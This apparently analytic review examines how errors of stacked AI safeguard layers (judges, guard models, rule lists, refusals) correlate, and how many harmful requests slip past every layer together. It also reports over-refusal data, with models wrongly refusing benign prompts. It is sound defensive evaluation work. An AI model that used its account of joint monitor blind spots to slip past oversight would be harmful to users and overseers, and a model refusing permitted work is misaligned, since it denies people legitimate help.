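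Both kinds of measure can mislead. If several judges share a gap in their training, they will all miss the same requests, and those requests will count as hard in a score based on the judges' errors. A score based on human disagreement avoids that problem but can miss requests that are easy for people but hard for models. An evaluator should therefore try more than one measure and report the range. Yang's range of 31.8% to 61.8% doesn't show whether difficulty explains most of the overlap between judges, and the unexplained overlap isn't proof of a shared flaw.

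### The failed test for independence

A small sample can easily produce a phi near zero even when two layers' errors are moderately correlated, so that result doesn't prove the layers are independent. To show that any association is small, an evaluator can choose a range of acceptable phi values in advance and check whether the whole confidence interval falls inside it.

Yang used the odds ratio, which is the odds that one layer misses an action when the other also misses it, divided by the odds when the other catches it. The ratio is 1 if the layers miss independently, and Yang's acceptable range was 0.5 to 2. None of the rule list's four pairs passed. Three had too little data to pass even if their observed odds ratio had been exactly 1. The fourth, with Sonnet, had an interval from 0.36 to 1.35, which extends below 0.5, so the two layers' misses may have overlapped much less than chance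 would predict.

A second test, which required phi to be between −0.30 and 0.30, was too easy. All four pairs passed, but so did the pair of GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, whose odds ratio was about 8.5. Yang had said in advance that a test such a pair could pass would not count as evidence of independence, and so rejected this one.

### Two details that changed the results

GPT-5.5 returned "review" for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, while the other judges each did so for 2 to 17. Yang lists five conclusions that depended on whether "review" counted as a catch.

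| Result | "Review" as catch | "Review" as miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.5's phi with the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
| Comparisons in which a stack with the rule list did significantly better than one with only judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Actions GPT-5.5 caught as a fourth judge | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers for GPT-5.5 with a Claude judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

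Yang describes all five as reversals, although the last three are changes in size. In every case, counting "review" as a catch made GPT-5.5 look better. Yang had no data on human reviewers. An evaluator who doesn't know how reviewers would decide should report results both with and without "review" counted as a catch.

Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of these, the only sign of the switch was a field in the log that named the model. The older version judged 79% of the harmful actions in the third test set but only 32% of those in the first, so a difference between the sets could be partly due to the change in version. Yang had planned to base the main analysis on whichever version answered most batches, but dropped the plan because it would have left only 279 harmful actions.

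Yang later repeated the test with fixed model versions. Counting "review" as a catch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 harmful actions, compared with 95 for Claude Sonnet 5 in the main test. But the pattern of overlap hardly changed. On the stricter count, pairs of judges were worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and pairs that included the rule list were worth 1.88 to 2.18. This suggests that each layer's miss rate needs measuring again after every model update, while the difference between the two kinds of pair is more stable.

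### The 180 cases left out

The most important limit of Yang's study for borderline requests is that the 180 actions labelled "warn" count towards neither the misses nor the false alarms. These actions may go ahead with a caution to the operator. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), which introduced the first two test sets, gives the example of an agent reading a file that often contains passwords. Reading a project's introductory notes, by contrast, is allowed without a caution.

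These actions are 16% of the total and the closest thing in the data to borderline requests. In a follow-up report, also called *AgentTrust* (2026), Yang found that the rule list's remaining errors on the first two test sets were concentrated in this "warn" class, which the report describes as subjective.

Yang had already removed other borderline cases from the third test set. A human annotator relabelled its 224 original actions without seeing the existing labels, and Yang dropped the 31 on which the two labels differed. In all 31, one label was "warn" and the other was "allow" or "block". So the measured correlations mostly describe actions with fairly clear labels.

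A made-up example shows how much the missing cases could matter. Suppose experts decided that 90 of the 180 should have been blocked, and that the rule list and Opus each missed 36 of those 90. If their misses among the 90 were independent, the joint miss rate over all 650 harmful actions would rise from 1.25% to 3.3%, and the pair would be worth 1.85 layers. If they missed the same 36, the joint miss rate would be 6.6%, and the pair would be worth 1.47 layers. We can't tell from the published results which is closer to the truth.

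Researchers could start to find out without running any model again, because Yang has published every layer's verdict on all 1,119 actions. The text of the first two test sets, which contain 136 of the "warn" actions, is also public. Several people could relabel those 136 under a written policy and count the joint errors. The sample would be small, and agent actions differ from requests to a chat service, but this would directly measure joint errors on cases that the study left out.

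### How many requests a test needs

Joint misses are rare when both layers are good, so even a large test may contain only a few. Seven joint misses among 560 harmful actions give a rate of 1.25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 2.6%. The true rate could plausibly be half or almost twice the 1.4% expected if the layers failed independently.

The next table shows roughly how many harmful requests a test needs when two layers have the same miss rate and are independent. The last column gives the number needed for an 80% chance of passing a test like Yang's, which requires the odds ratio to be between 0.5 and 2.

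| Each layer misses | Joint miss rate | For a 95% chance of seeing one joint miss | To estimate the joint miss rate to within about half its value | To show near-independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16% | 18 | 80 | 310 |
| 20% | 4% | 75 | 370 | 700 |
| 10% | 1% | 300 | 1,500 | 2,200 |
| 5% | 0.25% | 1,200 | 6,100 | 7,900 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 30,000 | 150,000 | 180,000 |

These are numbers of harmful requests, which may be very rare in ordinary traffic. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 requests should be stopped, and two layers together flag 950 of them along with 1,050 harmless ones. The 50 harmful requests that both layers missed are among the 98,000 that neither flagged. A random sample of 5,000 unflagged requests would contain, on average, only two or three of them.

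An unrelated screening model can make joint misses easier to find by ranking the unflagged requests, but showing that joint misses are rare still requires a large random sample. If the model puts 40 of the 50 joint misses among its 4,000 most suspicious requests, people can find those 40 by labelling all 4,000. They would then need a random sample of the other 94,000. If they labelled 2,000 of those and found nothing harmful, there could still be about 140 joint misses in the rest.

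Testing borderline requests separately takes far fewer requests, because layers miss more of them. If each layer independently misses 40% of the borderline requests that should be stopped, about 320 such requests are enough to estimate the joint miss rate to within a quarter of its value. If one borderline request in five should be stopped, the evaluator needs to label about 1,600 to find those 320. Having five people label each request would take 8,000 judgments, roughly half the number that Li and colleagues collected for their study of disagreement about harm.

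## What agreement across language models adds

Few developers have tested their own safeguard stack as Yang did, with every layer judging every request. But researchers have compared hundreds of language models on the same exam questions, and developers build most guard and judge models from similar models. If language models tend to make the same mistakes, safeguards built from them probably do too. The exam results support this only weakly, because most of the exams are multiple-choice, and choosing the same wrong answer is different from misjudging the same request.

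### Choosing the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. Most of their data came from two public leaderboards, HuggingFace's (349 models, 12,032 questions) and Stanford's Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions). For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

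On Helm, when both models in a pair answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so models picking among them at random would agree 33% of the time. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random picks. All of the HuggingFace pairs and 97.5% of the Helm pairs agreed more often than random picks would.

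Random picking is a low baseline, though, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. If 70% of the wrong answers to a question go to one option and 15% to each of the other two, two models that pick independently will still agree 54% of the time when both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimates a separate baseline for each question from the wrong answers of other models. The 60% on Helm might be far above a baseline like that or only slightly above it.

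The differences between pairs are more informative, since every pair on a leaderboard answered the same questions. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for two with the same base architecture. On Helm, a shared company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. For two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, Kim and colleagues' regression predicts agreement of about 74%. A developer who combines the best models from two vendors may therefore get a pair whose errors are more alike than usual.

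On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on about 22% of all questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that links the two models. Running both on a common test exposed a connection that a developer relying on model cards to trace ancestry would have missed.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for agreement by chance. For each question, they calculate the probability that two models would pick the same option, given the probabilities each model assigns to the options. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$. The agreement expected from two independent models is

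$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)\,\overline{\left(\frac{1}{k-1}\right)},$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, $k$ is the number of options in a question, and the bar means an average over questions. Chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA, is then

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

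The measure is 0 for independent models and positive when they agree more than expected from their accuracies. Like the random-pick baseline, it assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band. CAPA rose with accuracy on both test collections. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend, but they didn't establish a cause. Their models also came from the HuggingFace leaderboard, so this result and the accuracy effect Kim and colleagues found are partly the same evidence.

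Both studies also found that similarity between models skews how one judges another. In one of Goel and colleagues' tests, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked free-text answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although the two models had scored 41% and 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher marks, even after adjustment for accuracy. A judge model that checks a main model from its own family may likewise accept errors it would have made itself.

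### Why a yes-or-no verdict is different

A safeguard can be wrong about a given request in only one way, so two safeguards that both err always give the same wrong verdict. Kim and colleagues' measure of how often two models agree when both are wrong would therefore be 100% for any pair of safeguards, even if their errors were independent. A stack's joint miss rate depends instead on how often two layers err on the same request.

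The next table shows how much the two can differ. In its example, two models each get 200 of 1,000 four-option questions wrong, and each gives all its answers with full confidence.

| | Errors overlap by chance | Errors overlap heavily | Errors on the same questions, always with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 40 | 120 | 200 |
| Same wrong answer | 24 | 72 | 0 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 60% | 60% | 0% |
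| CAPA | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Phi | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

An agreement rate of 60% is compatible with a phi of 0 or 0.50, so the Helm result does not determine a joint miss rate. In the last column, the models never give the same wrong answer, but if every wrong answer were a miss, the second model would catch none of the first model's misses. CAPA is nearly the same in that column as in the one beside it. On yes-or-no questions, CAPA reduces to an older measure called error consistency, which equals phi when the two models have equal error rates.

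Multiple-choice tests also have quirks that safeguards lack. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for particular answer letters, and that pattern depended on a single small model. The nearest equivalent in a safeguard is a general tendency to answer "safe", which raises its miss rate but doesn't by itself make its misses coincide with another safeguard's.

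Tests with two possible answers are closer to the safeguard problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), six frontier models judged which of two responses was better. They were right 89% of the time on the general benchmark RewardBench, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.44. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a preference dataset made for safety training, their accuracy fell to 68% but the correlation hardly changed, at 0.41. Two judges with that accuracy and correlation would both be wrong on about 19% of the pairs, compared with 10% if their errors were independent. Some of those errors may reflect disputed labels, which would inflate the correlation.

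On RewardBench, the correlation between frontier judges from different providers was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini judges. This fits Yang's result that a judge from another vendor reduced the overlap little, if at all. The correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight one was only 0.07. The lower figure fits the finding that similarly capable models share more errors, although the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

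*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the features of 300 writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them, or 5.7%. To produce that many unanimous errors, independent models with equal error rates would each have to be wrong 49% of the time, about as often as if they were guessing. The study also separated features that the models wrongly attributed to a script from features they failed to recognise. Some of the unanimous errors may be mistakes in the reference database.

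These results give developers reason to expect that two capable models' errors will be positively correlated, even if the models come from different vendors. Developers can't use the results to determine phi for a particular stack, because none of the tests used that stack's policy, traffic or combination of layers.

### Ensembles that fail together

A majority vote can't correct an error that all the voting models share. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. They also formed four three-model ensembles that answered by majority vote. On average, all three members chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions when given only the question and 6.5% when also given retrieved reference text.

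The highest rate of unanimous errors was 9.0%, for an ensemble of large models from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek that received the retrieved text. The ensemble got 26 of the 200 questions wrong, and its members were unanimous on 18 of those. Three Qwen models of different sizes, also given the retrieved text, were unanimously wrong on 11 questions. The difference is too small to show that mixing companies increases unanimous errors, but there is no sign that it reduced them. All three models in the mixed ensemble read the same retrieved text, which may have misled them all.

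The mixed ensemble's unanimous failures fell from 9.0% to 2.0% when the models received a clinician's explanation of the correct answer with one distracting sentence added. The clinician knew the answer when writing the explanation, so the improvement would be smaller in a real service.

Counting only the questions where models all choose the same wrong option understates the problem for a stack of safeguards, because it leaves out questions where they all choose different wrong options. Wind and colleagues also recorded high-risk errors, which are closer to a safeguard's miss. A model made one when it chose an option that a radiologist had marked as plausibly leading to serious harm if a doctor acted on it. Without extra text, the average model made a high-risk error on 12% of questions. The 15 worst questions, 7.5% of the test, accounted for about 46% of all these errors.

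That concentration sets a lower limit on the overlap. Even if the other errors were spread as evenly as possible over the remaining 185 questions, an average pair of models would both make a high-risk error on at least 4.4% of questions. If errors were independent, the figure would be 1.4%. For two models with the average error rate, 4.4% corresponds to a phi of about 0.28. Differences in difficulty between questions could produce this overlap on their own, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

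Shared errors affect a majority vote and a stack differently. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. A stack fails only when every layer misses, so its comparable failure rate is 1.6%, against 15.7% for the vote. Even 1.6% is far higher than independent errors would produce, since 15 independent models that were each wrong half the time would all be wrong on only 0.003% of questions. A developer couldn't simply add 15 layers, though, because their false refusals would accumulate.

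### The same biology prompts for 19 models

Refusals are more relevant here than exam answers, because a model's refusal training is itself a safeguard. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, May 2026) sent 141 prompts about protein design to 19 models, five times each. The prompts form 47 sets of three that share a task but differ in the target: a human protein (benign), a protein from a dangerous pathogen (borderline), and a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism (dual-use). The benchmark assigns these tiers by fixed rules about the target, so "borderline" here doesn't mean that informed people disagreed about the prompt.

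Refusal rates on identical prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across models. In a statistical model of the refusals, the variance was 2.70 between models and 0.85 between prompts, both on the log-odds scale. A model one standard deviation stricter than average therefore has about five times the odds of refusing a given prompt, while a prompt one standard deviation more likely to be refused raises the odds about 2.5 times. The 0.85 probably leaves out differences between tiers and between kinds of task, because the main regression accounts for those separately.

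Large differences in strictness don't make errors independent, because two models can rank prompts in the same order of risk but start refusing at different levels of risk. Unequal refusal rates also lower the maximum possible phi. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.20 refused 46.3% of the time and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 refused 94.6%, so phi between their refusals could be at most about 0.22.

Another fifteen prompts, which every model should have refused, show the same pattern. Eight models refused at least 95% of the time and three refused about 1% of the time, but the prompts differed little, with each refused in 49% to 70% of trials. Because the prompts were so similar in difficulty, the average pair of models can both fail to refuse at most 1.1 percentage points more often than if their errors were independent. On clear-cut prompts written from templates, refusal therefore depends much more on the model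 than on the prompt.

By majority vote over the five runs, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gave the same verdict on all 141 prompts, and in individual runs they differed 6 times out of 703. Opus 4.7 refused every prompt the earlier versions had refused, plus 23 more, 21 of them benign. On the benign tier, Opus 4.5 refused 32.9% of the time and Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. Because of this gap, phi, the correlation between their refusals, can't exceed about 0.39 on that tier.

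The agreement may come from a shared filter rather than from the models themselves. Judges assigned safety policy as the reason for 99.8% of the refusals by Anthropic's models. On the 15 clearly harmful prompts, Anthropic's service returned all its refusals as filtered content. Weidener and colleagues therefore attribute the refusals to Anthropic's service as a whole, which may include filters before or after the model. A developer who sent each request to both Opus versions might be running the same filter twice.

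As with agreement between guard models, correlated refusals aren't necessarily correlated errors. Weidener and colleagues calculated their correlations over all three tiers together, so high values partly reflect shared good judgement. To find shared errors, an evaluator would have to analyse each tier separately and ask experts which borderline prompts deserved a refusal, a step Weidener and colleagues leave for future work.

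### The negative correlations

Some correlations in *RefusalBench* were negative, which would be very useful in a stack if it meant that one model refuses what another lets through. The refusals of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 correlated at −0.23 to −0.33 with those of the four Anthropic models. Weidener and colleagues conclude that the two providers follow irreconcilable refusal logics, with Anthropic's models refusing hands-on design tasks and R1 refusing scripting tasks.

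However, R1 refused almost nothing. Its strict refusal rate, which counts direct refusals and deflections, was 0.3%, or about 2 of 705 trials, with one in the benign tier and one in the borderline tier. Three of the four Anthropic models refused about 75% of the time. If R1 refused two of the 141 prompts, its correlation with one of these models could be no lower than about −0.21, even if the Anthropic model answered both. The reported correlations are all lower than that.

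The likely explanation is that the definition of refusal changes. Weidener and colleagues define it in one place as a direct refusal or a "non-responsive" reply (off-topic, cut off or empty). Elsewhere they count direct refusals and deflections, and a supplement describes the main measure as including all three kinds of reply. The same supplement reports an 11.9% refusal rate for R1 on benign prompts, while the strict rate is 0.4%. Non-responsive replies must account for nearly all of the difference.

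R1's supposed refusals were concentrated in scripting prompts, which Anthropic's models answered more often than most. If R1 often gave unusable replies to these prompts, perhaps because a long chain of reasoning ran out of space, its refusals would correlate negatively with those of Anthropic's models even without an opposing safety policy. In a follow-up test with a different panel of judges, one judge labelled 58% of replies non-responsive, but a manual check found substantial technical content in the affected replies. An apparent reversal in R1's behaviour disappeared once Weidener and colleagues excluded that label. They report that the fault didn't affect the main panel, so it shows only how unreliable the non-responsive label can be.

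The negative correlations are therefore poor evidence that safeguards from different companies catch what the others miss. R1 also refused only 14.7% of the clearly harmful prompts. A second layer that refuses so rarely would miss most of the harmful prompts the first layer missed, whatever the sign of the correlation.

### Prompts that a model had already refused

False-refusal benchmarks, which contain acceptable requests that look harmful, offer another way to compare models. *FalseReject* reports overlaps of 67% and 77% for one pair of models. If these are the shares of each model's refusals that the other model repeated, they mean little without the models' refusal rates, because a model that refuses 77% of all prompts will repeat 77% of another model's refusals by chance. The table shows three sets of refusal rates that fit both overlaps.

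| Model A refuses | Model B refuses | Both refuse | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 20% | 15% | 0.64 |
| 57% | 50% | 39% | 0.40 |
| 77% | 67% | 52% | 0 |

Such a wide range of rates is realistic for this benchmark. Among the 29 models that *FalseReject* tested, DeepSeek R1 refused about 12% of the prompts, while GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each refused more than half.

The way the developers chose the prompts can also distort the measured agreement between models. One language model wrote candidate prompts and revised them to provoke refusals, and the developers kept a prompt only if at least one model in a test pool refused it. Suppose models A and B each refuse 10% of 10,000 acceptable prompts, independently. Both refuse 100 prompts, each alone refuses another 900, and neither refuses the remaining 8,100. A benchmark that keeps only prompts refused by A or B discards those 8,100. Among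 the 1,900 that remain, each model refuses 53% and both refuse 5%, so phi falls from 0 to −0.90 and two independent models look almost perfectly complementary.

Keeping only the prompts that a third model refused can also raise the raw overlap between two models while lowering phi. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts contain alarming words, and models A, B and C each refuse half of those and 1% of the rest, independently within each group. Over all the prompts, B refuses 43% of those that A refuses, and phi is 0.39. Among the prompts that C refused, B refuses 50% of those that A refuses, but phi is only 0.13. The selected prompts are mostly alarming, which raises the overlap because B refuses such prompts more often, and lowers phi because they are more alike in difficulty. An evaluator can't correct for this without knowing which models were in the pool and how many prompts the benchmark's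 developers discarded.

Failures on prompts revised to provoke refusals also aren't incidental. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues took a related approach, automatically rewriting toxic prompts into safe ones that models were likely to refuse. The benchmark has 80,000 such prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000. Neither benchmark shows how often two models would wrongly refuse the same request in ordinary traffic.

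Older benchmarks have the opposite weakness, because current models refuse almost none of their prompts. In August 2026, Jordan sent prompts from ten public collections to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*). A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies both classified it as one.

| Benchmark | Refusal rates across the six models |
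|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.4% to 2.8% |
| OKTest and CoCoNot | at most 1.7% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 6.2% to 32.8% |
| *FalseReject* | 15.2% to 45.2% |

Even the strictest model refused only about seven of XSTest's 250 safe prompts. Two models refusing independently at that rate would share 0.2 refusals on average, which is far too few to estimate phi. Only benchmarks whose developers selected or rewrote prompts to provoke refusals still produce enough of them. Jordan also recorded blocks by the providers' own classifiers separately from the models' written refusals. Overlap studies should do the same, because a shared filter and similar refusal training need different remedies.

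Researchers could test the overlap directly with public data. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page provides the full replies of 26 models to 300 prompts, half acceptable and half toxic. These replies are enough to calculate, for each of the 325 pairs of models, how often both models fail to refuse a toxic prompt and how often both refuse an acceptable one. For each pair, the replies of the other 24 models could roughly indicate how difficult each prompt is.

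The published scores rely on matching refusal phrases, so researchers should first have people or a better judge rescore the replies. Two of the models scored exactly 0.5, as would a model that refused everything, and phi is undefined for such a model. The sample is also small. Two models that each miss 20% of the 150 toxic prompts would share only about six misses if their errors were independent, so averages over many pairs would be more reliable than the result for any one pair. The models date from 2024 or earlier and the toxic prompts are meant to be clearly harmful, so the joint misses would describe older models on clear cases. However, the calculation would need no new model runs, and researchers could reuse it on borderline prompts once they had labels for them.

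## When safeguards wrongly refuse the same requests

When any one layer can refuse a request, overlapping errors make false refusals rarer, although they make misses more common. Suppose two layers each wrongly refuse 10% of acceptable requests. If they always refuse the same ones, together they refuse 10%. If their errors are independent, the second layer also refuses 10% of the 90% that the first allowed, for a total of 19%.

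For two layers with false refusal rates $q_1$ and $q_2$, the total is

$$q_1 + q_2 - q_1q_2 - \phi\sqrt{q_1(1-q_1)\,q_2(1-q_2)}.$$

The last term has the same form as the one that raises the joint miss rate, but it is subtracted. Its phi comes only from acceptable requests, so it can differ from the phi for misses. Two layers may share most of their false refusals but few of their misses, or the reverse.

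If two safeguards each wrongly refuse 10% of acceptable requests, a correlation (phi) of 0.43 between their errors lowers the share refused by at least one of them from 19% to about 15%. If each also misses 10% of the requests it should stop, the same phi makes the rate at which both miss nearly five times as high as it would be if their errors were independent. But acceptable requests are usually far more common than those that should be stopped. Among 100,000 requests of which 1,000 should be stopped, this much correlation adds about 39 misses and removes about 3,800 false refusals.

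Alarming words are one likely cause of shared false refusals. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guard models on harmless prompts containing words typical of attempts to override a model's instructions. IBM's Granite guard wrongly flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.5% (only four prompts) and Llama Guard 4's from zero to 2.7% (only three). Training may also contribute. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models trained on responses with a fixed opening template wrongly refused more often than models trained only on explanations of the refusal.

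### Seven safeguards on harmless prompts

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how false refusals combine in a stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small chat model from 2023. They used 100 benign prompts that a benchmark pairs with harmful ones, and 400 prompts from OR-Bench. They counted any prompt that got no answer as a false refusal, whether a safeguard blocked it or the model declined.

| | 100 matched prompts | 400 OR-Bench prompts |
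|---|---|---|
| Total if false refusals overlapped completely | 39% | 86% |
| Prompts that at least one safeguard refused when tested separately | 60% | 90% |
| Total if false refusals were independent | 81% | 97% |
| Assembled stack | 83% | 99.5% |

The 60% lies between complete overlap and independence, so the safeguards refused many of the same prompts. Much of that overlap comes from the model they all protect. Vicuna refused 8% of the matched prompts with no safeguard, and each safeguard's rate includes the model's own refusals. The 81% was therefore calculated as if one model's refusals were seven independent sets of errors. If all seven tests included the same eight refusals and the remaining refusals were independent, the total would be about 68%. The same adjustment for OR-Bench gives about 92%, close to the 90% that Alotaibi and Ahmed found.

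The stacked safeguards refused all 60 of the matched prompts that at least one safeguard had refused on its own, plus 23 that none had. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals mainly to two safeguards that change how the model generates its answer. One adds instructions that prime the model to refuse. The other sends the model several copies of the prompt with some characters swapped, then returns one of the majority responses.

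In the full stack, the model receives the garbled copies and the priming instructions together. Suppose it refuses any prompt whose suspicion score reaches 10. A harmless prompt scores 6, the instructions add 3 and the garbling adds 2. Neither change alone causes a refusal, but together they raise the score to 11. Alotaibi and Ahmed also suggest that these changes altered the internal states that the stack's two probes read. That is harder to reconcile with their description of the stack, in which the probes run before either change.

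Other research also finds that refusals depend on the wording around the content. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), models asked to judge offensive text tended to refuse more often when the prompt did not force them to answer. A developer can't predict such interactions by testing each safeguard separately, and has to run acceptable requests through all of them together.

The totals are a poor guide to a current service. Llama-2-7B, the study's second model, also dates from 2023. It refused half of the matched prompts and 88% of the OR-Bench prompts without any safeguard. It refused everything with all seven safeguards, so its results can't show how false refusals combine. By comparison, none of Jordan's six current models refused more than a third of OR-Bench's hard subset.

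The guard model also performed unusually badly. It raised Vicuna's refusal rate on OR-Bench by 19 percentage points, whereas Llama Guard rejected only 22 of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts in *HE-Guardrail* (2026). Different guard versions or prompt samples might explain the gap.

A guard also tends to make fewer false refusals on ordinary traffic than on prompts chosen to look harmful. The guards introduced in *PGuard* (2026) wrongly stopped an average of 6.1% to 15.4% of harmless queries from XSTest and OR-Bench, depending on the version. On ordinary text, they wrongly stopped 3.7% to 5.1% of queries and 2.3% to 2.8% of responses. At the higher of these rates, a service that checked both queries and responses would wrongly stop 5.1% of exchanges if the errors overlapped completely and 7.7% if they were independent.

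The gap between ordinary and harmful-looking prompts can be much wider than this. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one probe's threshold to block 1% of a collection of general instructions, and the probe then blocked 26% of the matched benign prompts.

### Sending disagreements to a person

A developer can follow the layers' verdict when they agree and ask a person when they don't, instead of letting any single layer refuse a request. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) uses this approach to label historical documents with two models. When both models make the same error, nobody reviews it, and the paper calls this a "silent" failure. Such failures should be rare in transcription if the models err independently, since two misreadings of a word will seldom produce the same wrong text. Safety verdicts lack this protection because the only options are to allow or refuse, so two layers that are both wrong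 about a request always agree.

The next table shows what happens to 1,000 requests, either all harmful or all acceptable, when each layer gets 10% of them wrong.

| Phi | Sent to a person | Errors that nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 10 |
| 0.43 | about 103 | about 49 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 |

As phi rises, the review queue gets shorter and silent errors increase, so a manager could mistake a failing check for an efficient one. Correlation between false refusals also stops being an advantage. If reviewers always decide correctly, only the false refusals that both layers make remain, and their rate rises from 1% to about 4.9% as phi goes from 0 to 0.43.

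*Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of models from different companies agreeing on answers that people reject. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic classified students' mistakes in 100 tutoring dialogues. Agreement between pairs of models, measured by kappa, was 0.76 to 0.78, but their agreement with the human consensus was 0.52 to 0.60. Two trained raters had a kappa of 0.59 before they discussed their differences, so the task was ambiguous for people too. If people had reviewed only the dialogues on which the models disagreed, they would have missed many that they would have classified differently from the models.

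*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found a similar pattern in multiple-choice questions about images. For 134 questions, or 8.9% of the benchmark, every usable model answer was the same option, and it contradicted the answer key. The key may be wrong for some of these questions, but a check for disagreement between models would have flagged none of them.

Reviewers can still catch many errors by checking cases where two verdicts disagree, if the verdicts are based on different information. *The record is part of the task* (2026) compared a classifier's verdicts on two written records of each aviation safety incident. The verdicts differed in 11.3% of cases. Reviewing these cases caught more errors than reviewing the same number of low-confidence predictions, at every review size from 1% to 30% of cases. This was an exploratory analysis of a balanced dataset, so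 it doesn't show how many errors reviewers would find in a live service. A developer could try the same idea by having one layer judge the request alone and another judge it with the earlier conversation.

Not every disagreement between moderation models needs human review. Majumdar and colleagues found that two models sometimes gave different labels, such as "sexual" and "porn", to content that both classified as unsafe. In other cases, one model labeled a post rude and the other labeled it safe. If a service blocks all unsafe content in the same way, only the second kind of disagreement matters.

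Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, used the reasons behind verdicts to choose cases for review. They gave one language model five prompts, each stressing a different concern, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. Each of the five resulting agents judged 1,000 items from a hate-speech dataset, deciding whether to keep or remove each item and explaining why. Software then measured how similar the explanations were. The table shows how much human annotators disagreed about the items, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents counted as agreeing if at least four gave the same verdict.

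| | Similar reasons | Different reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Agents agreed | 0.59 (41 items) | 0.34 (197 items) |
| Agents disagreed | 0.81 (127 items) | 0.73 (635 items) |

The agents disagreed on 762 items, far too many for most review teams. The 127 items on which they gave similar reasons for opposite verdicts would be easier to review, and people disagreed about those the most. People also disagreed more when the agents agreed for similar reasons than when they agreed for different ones, although there were only 41 such items.

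This method finds disputed content rather than errors. All five agents ran on the same model, so they could all reach the same wrong verdict. When Wawer and Chudziak gave all five the same prompt, the method did no better than measuring how much the agents' explanations differed.

A safeguard's confidence is an easier signal to obtain, but it may not identify disputed cases. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) tested an inexpensive moderation model on 142,658 online comments, each rated by several people. The model's confidence was almost unrelated to how much the raters disagreed. Using low confidence to find the most disputed quarter of comments scored 0.46, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The model was often most certain about sarcastic or coded comments that divided the raters.

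Asking the model six narrower questions about insults, threats and other kinds of toxicity worked better. The uncertainty of its answers scored 0.75, but only 0.52 on the hate-speech dataset that Wawer and Chudziak also used. The questions apparently have to match what people disagree about.

Yadav also asked which comments should be sent for review. In the main example, the penalty is 5 for missing a toxic comment, 1 for wrongly removing a comment and 0.5 for a review. If the chance that a comment is toxic is $p$, the expected penalty is $5p$ for leaving it up and $1-p$ for removing it. Review therefore has the lowest expected penalty only when $p$ is between 10% and 50%. A comment that splits the raters evenly is at the top of this range, where removal and review have the same expected penalty.

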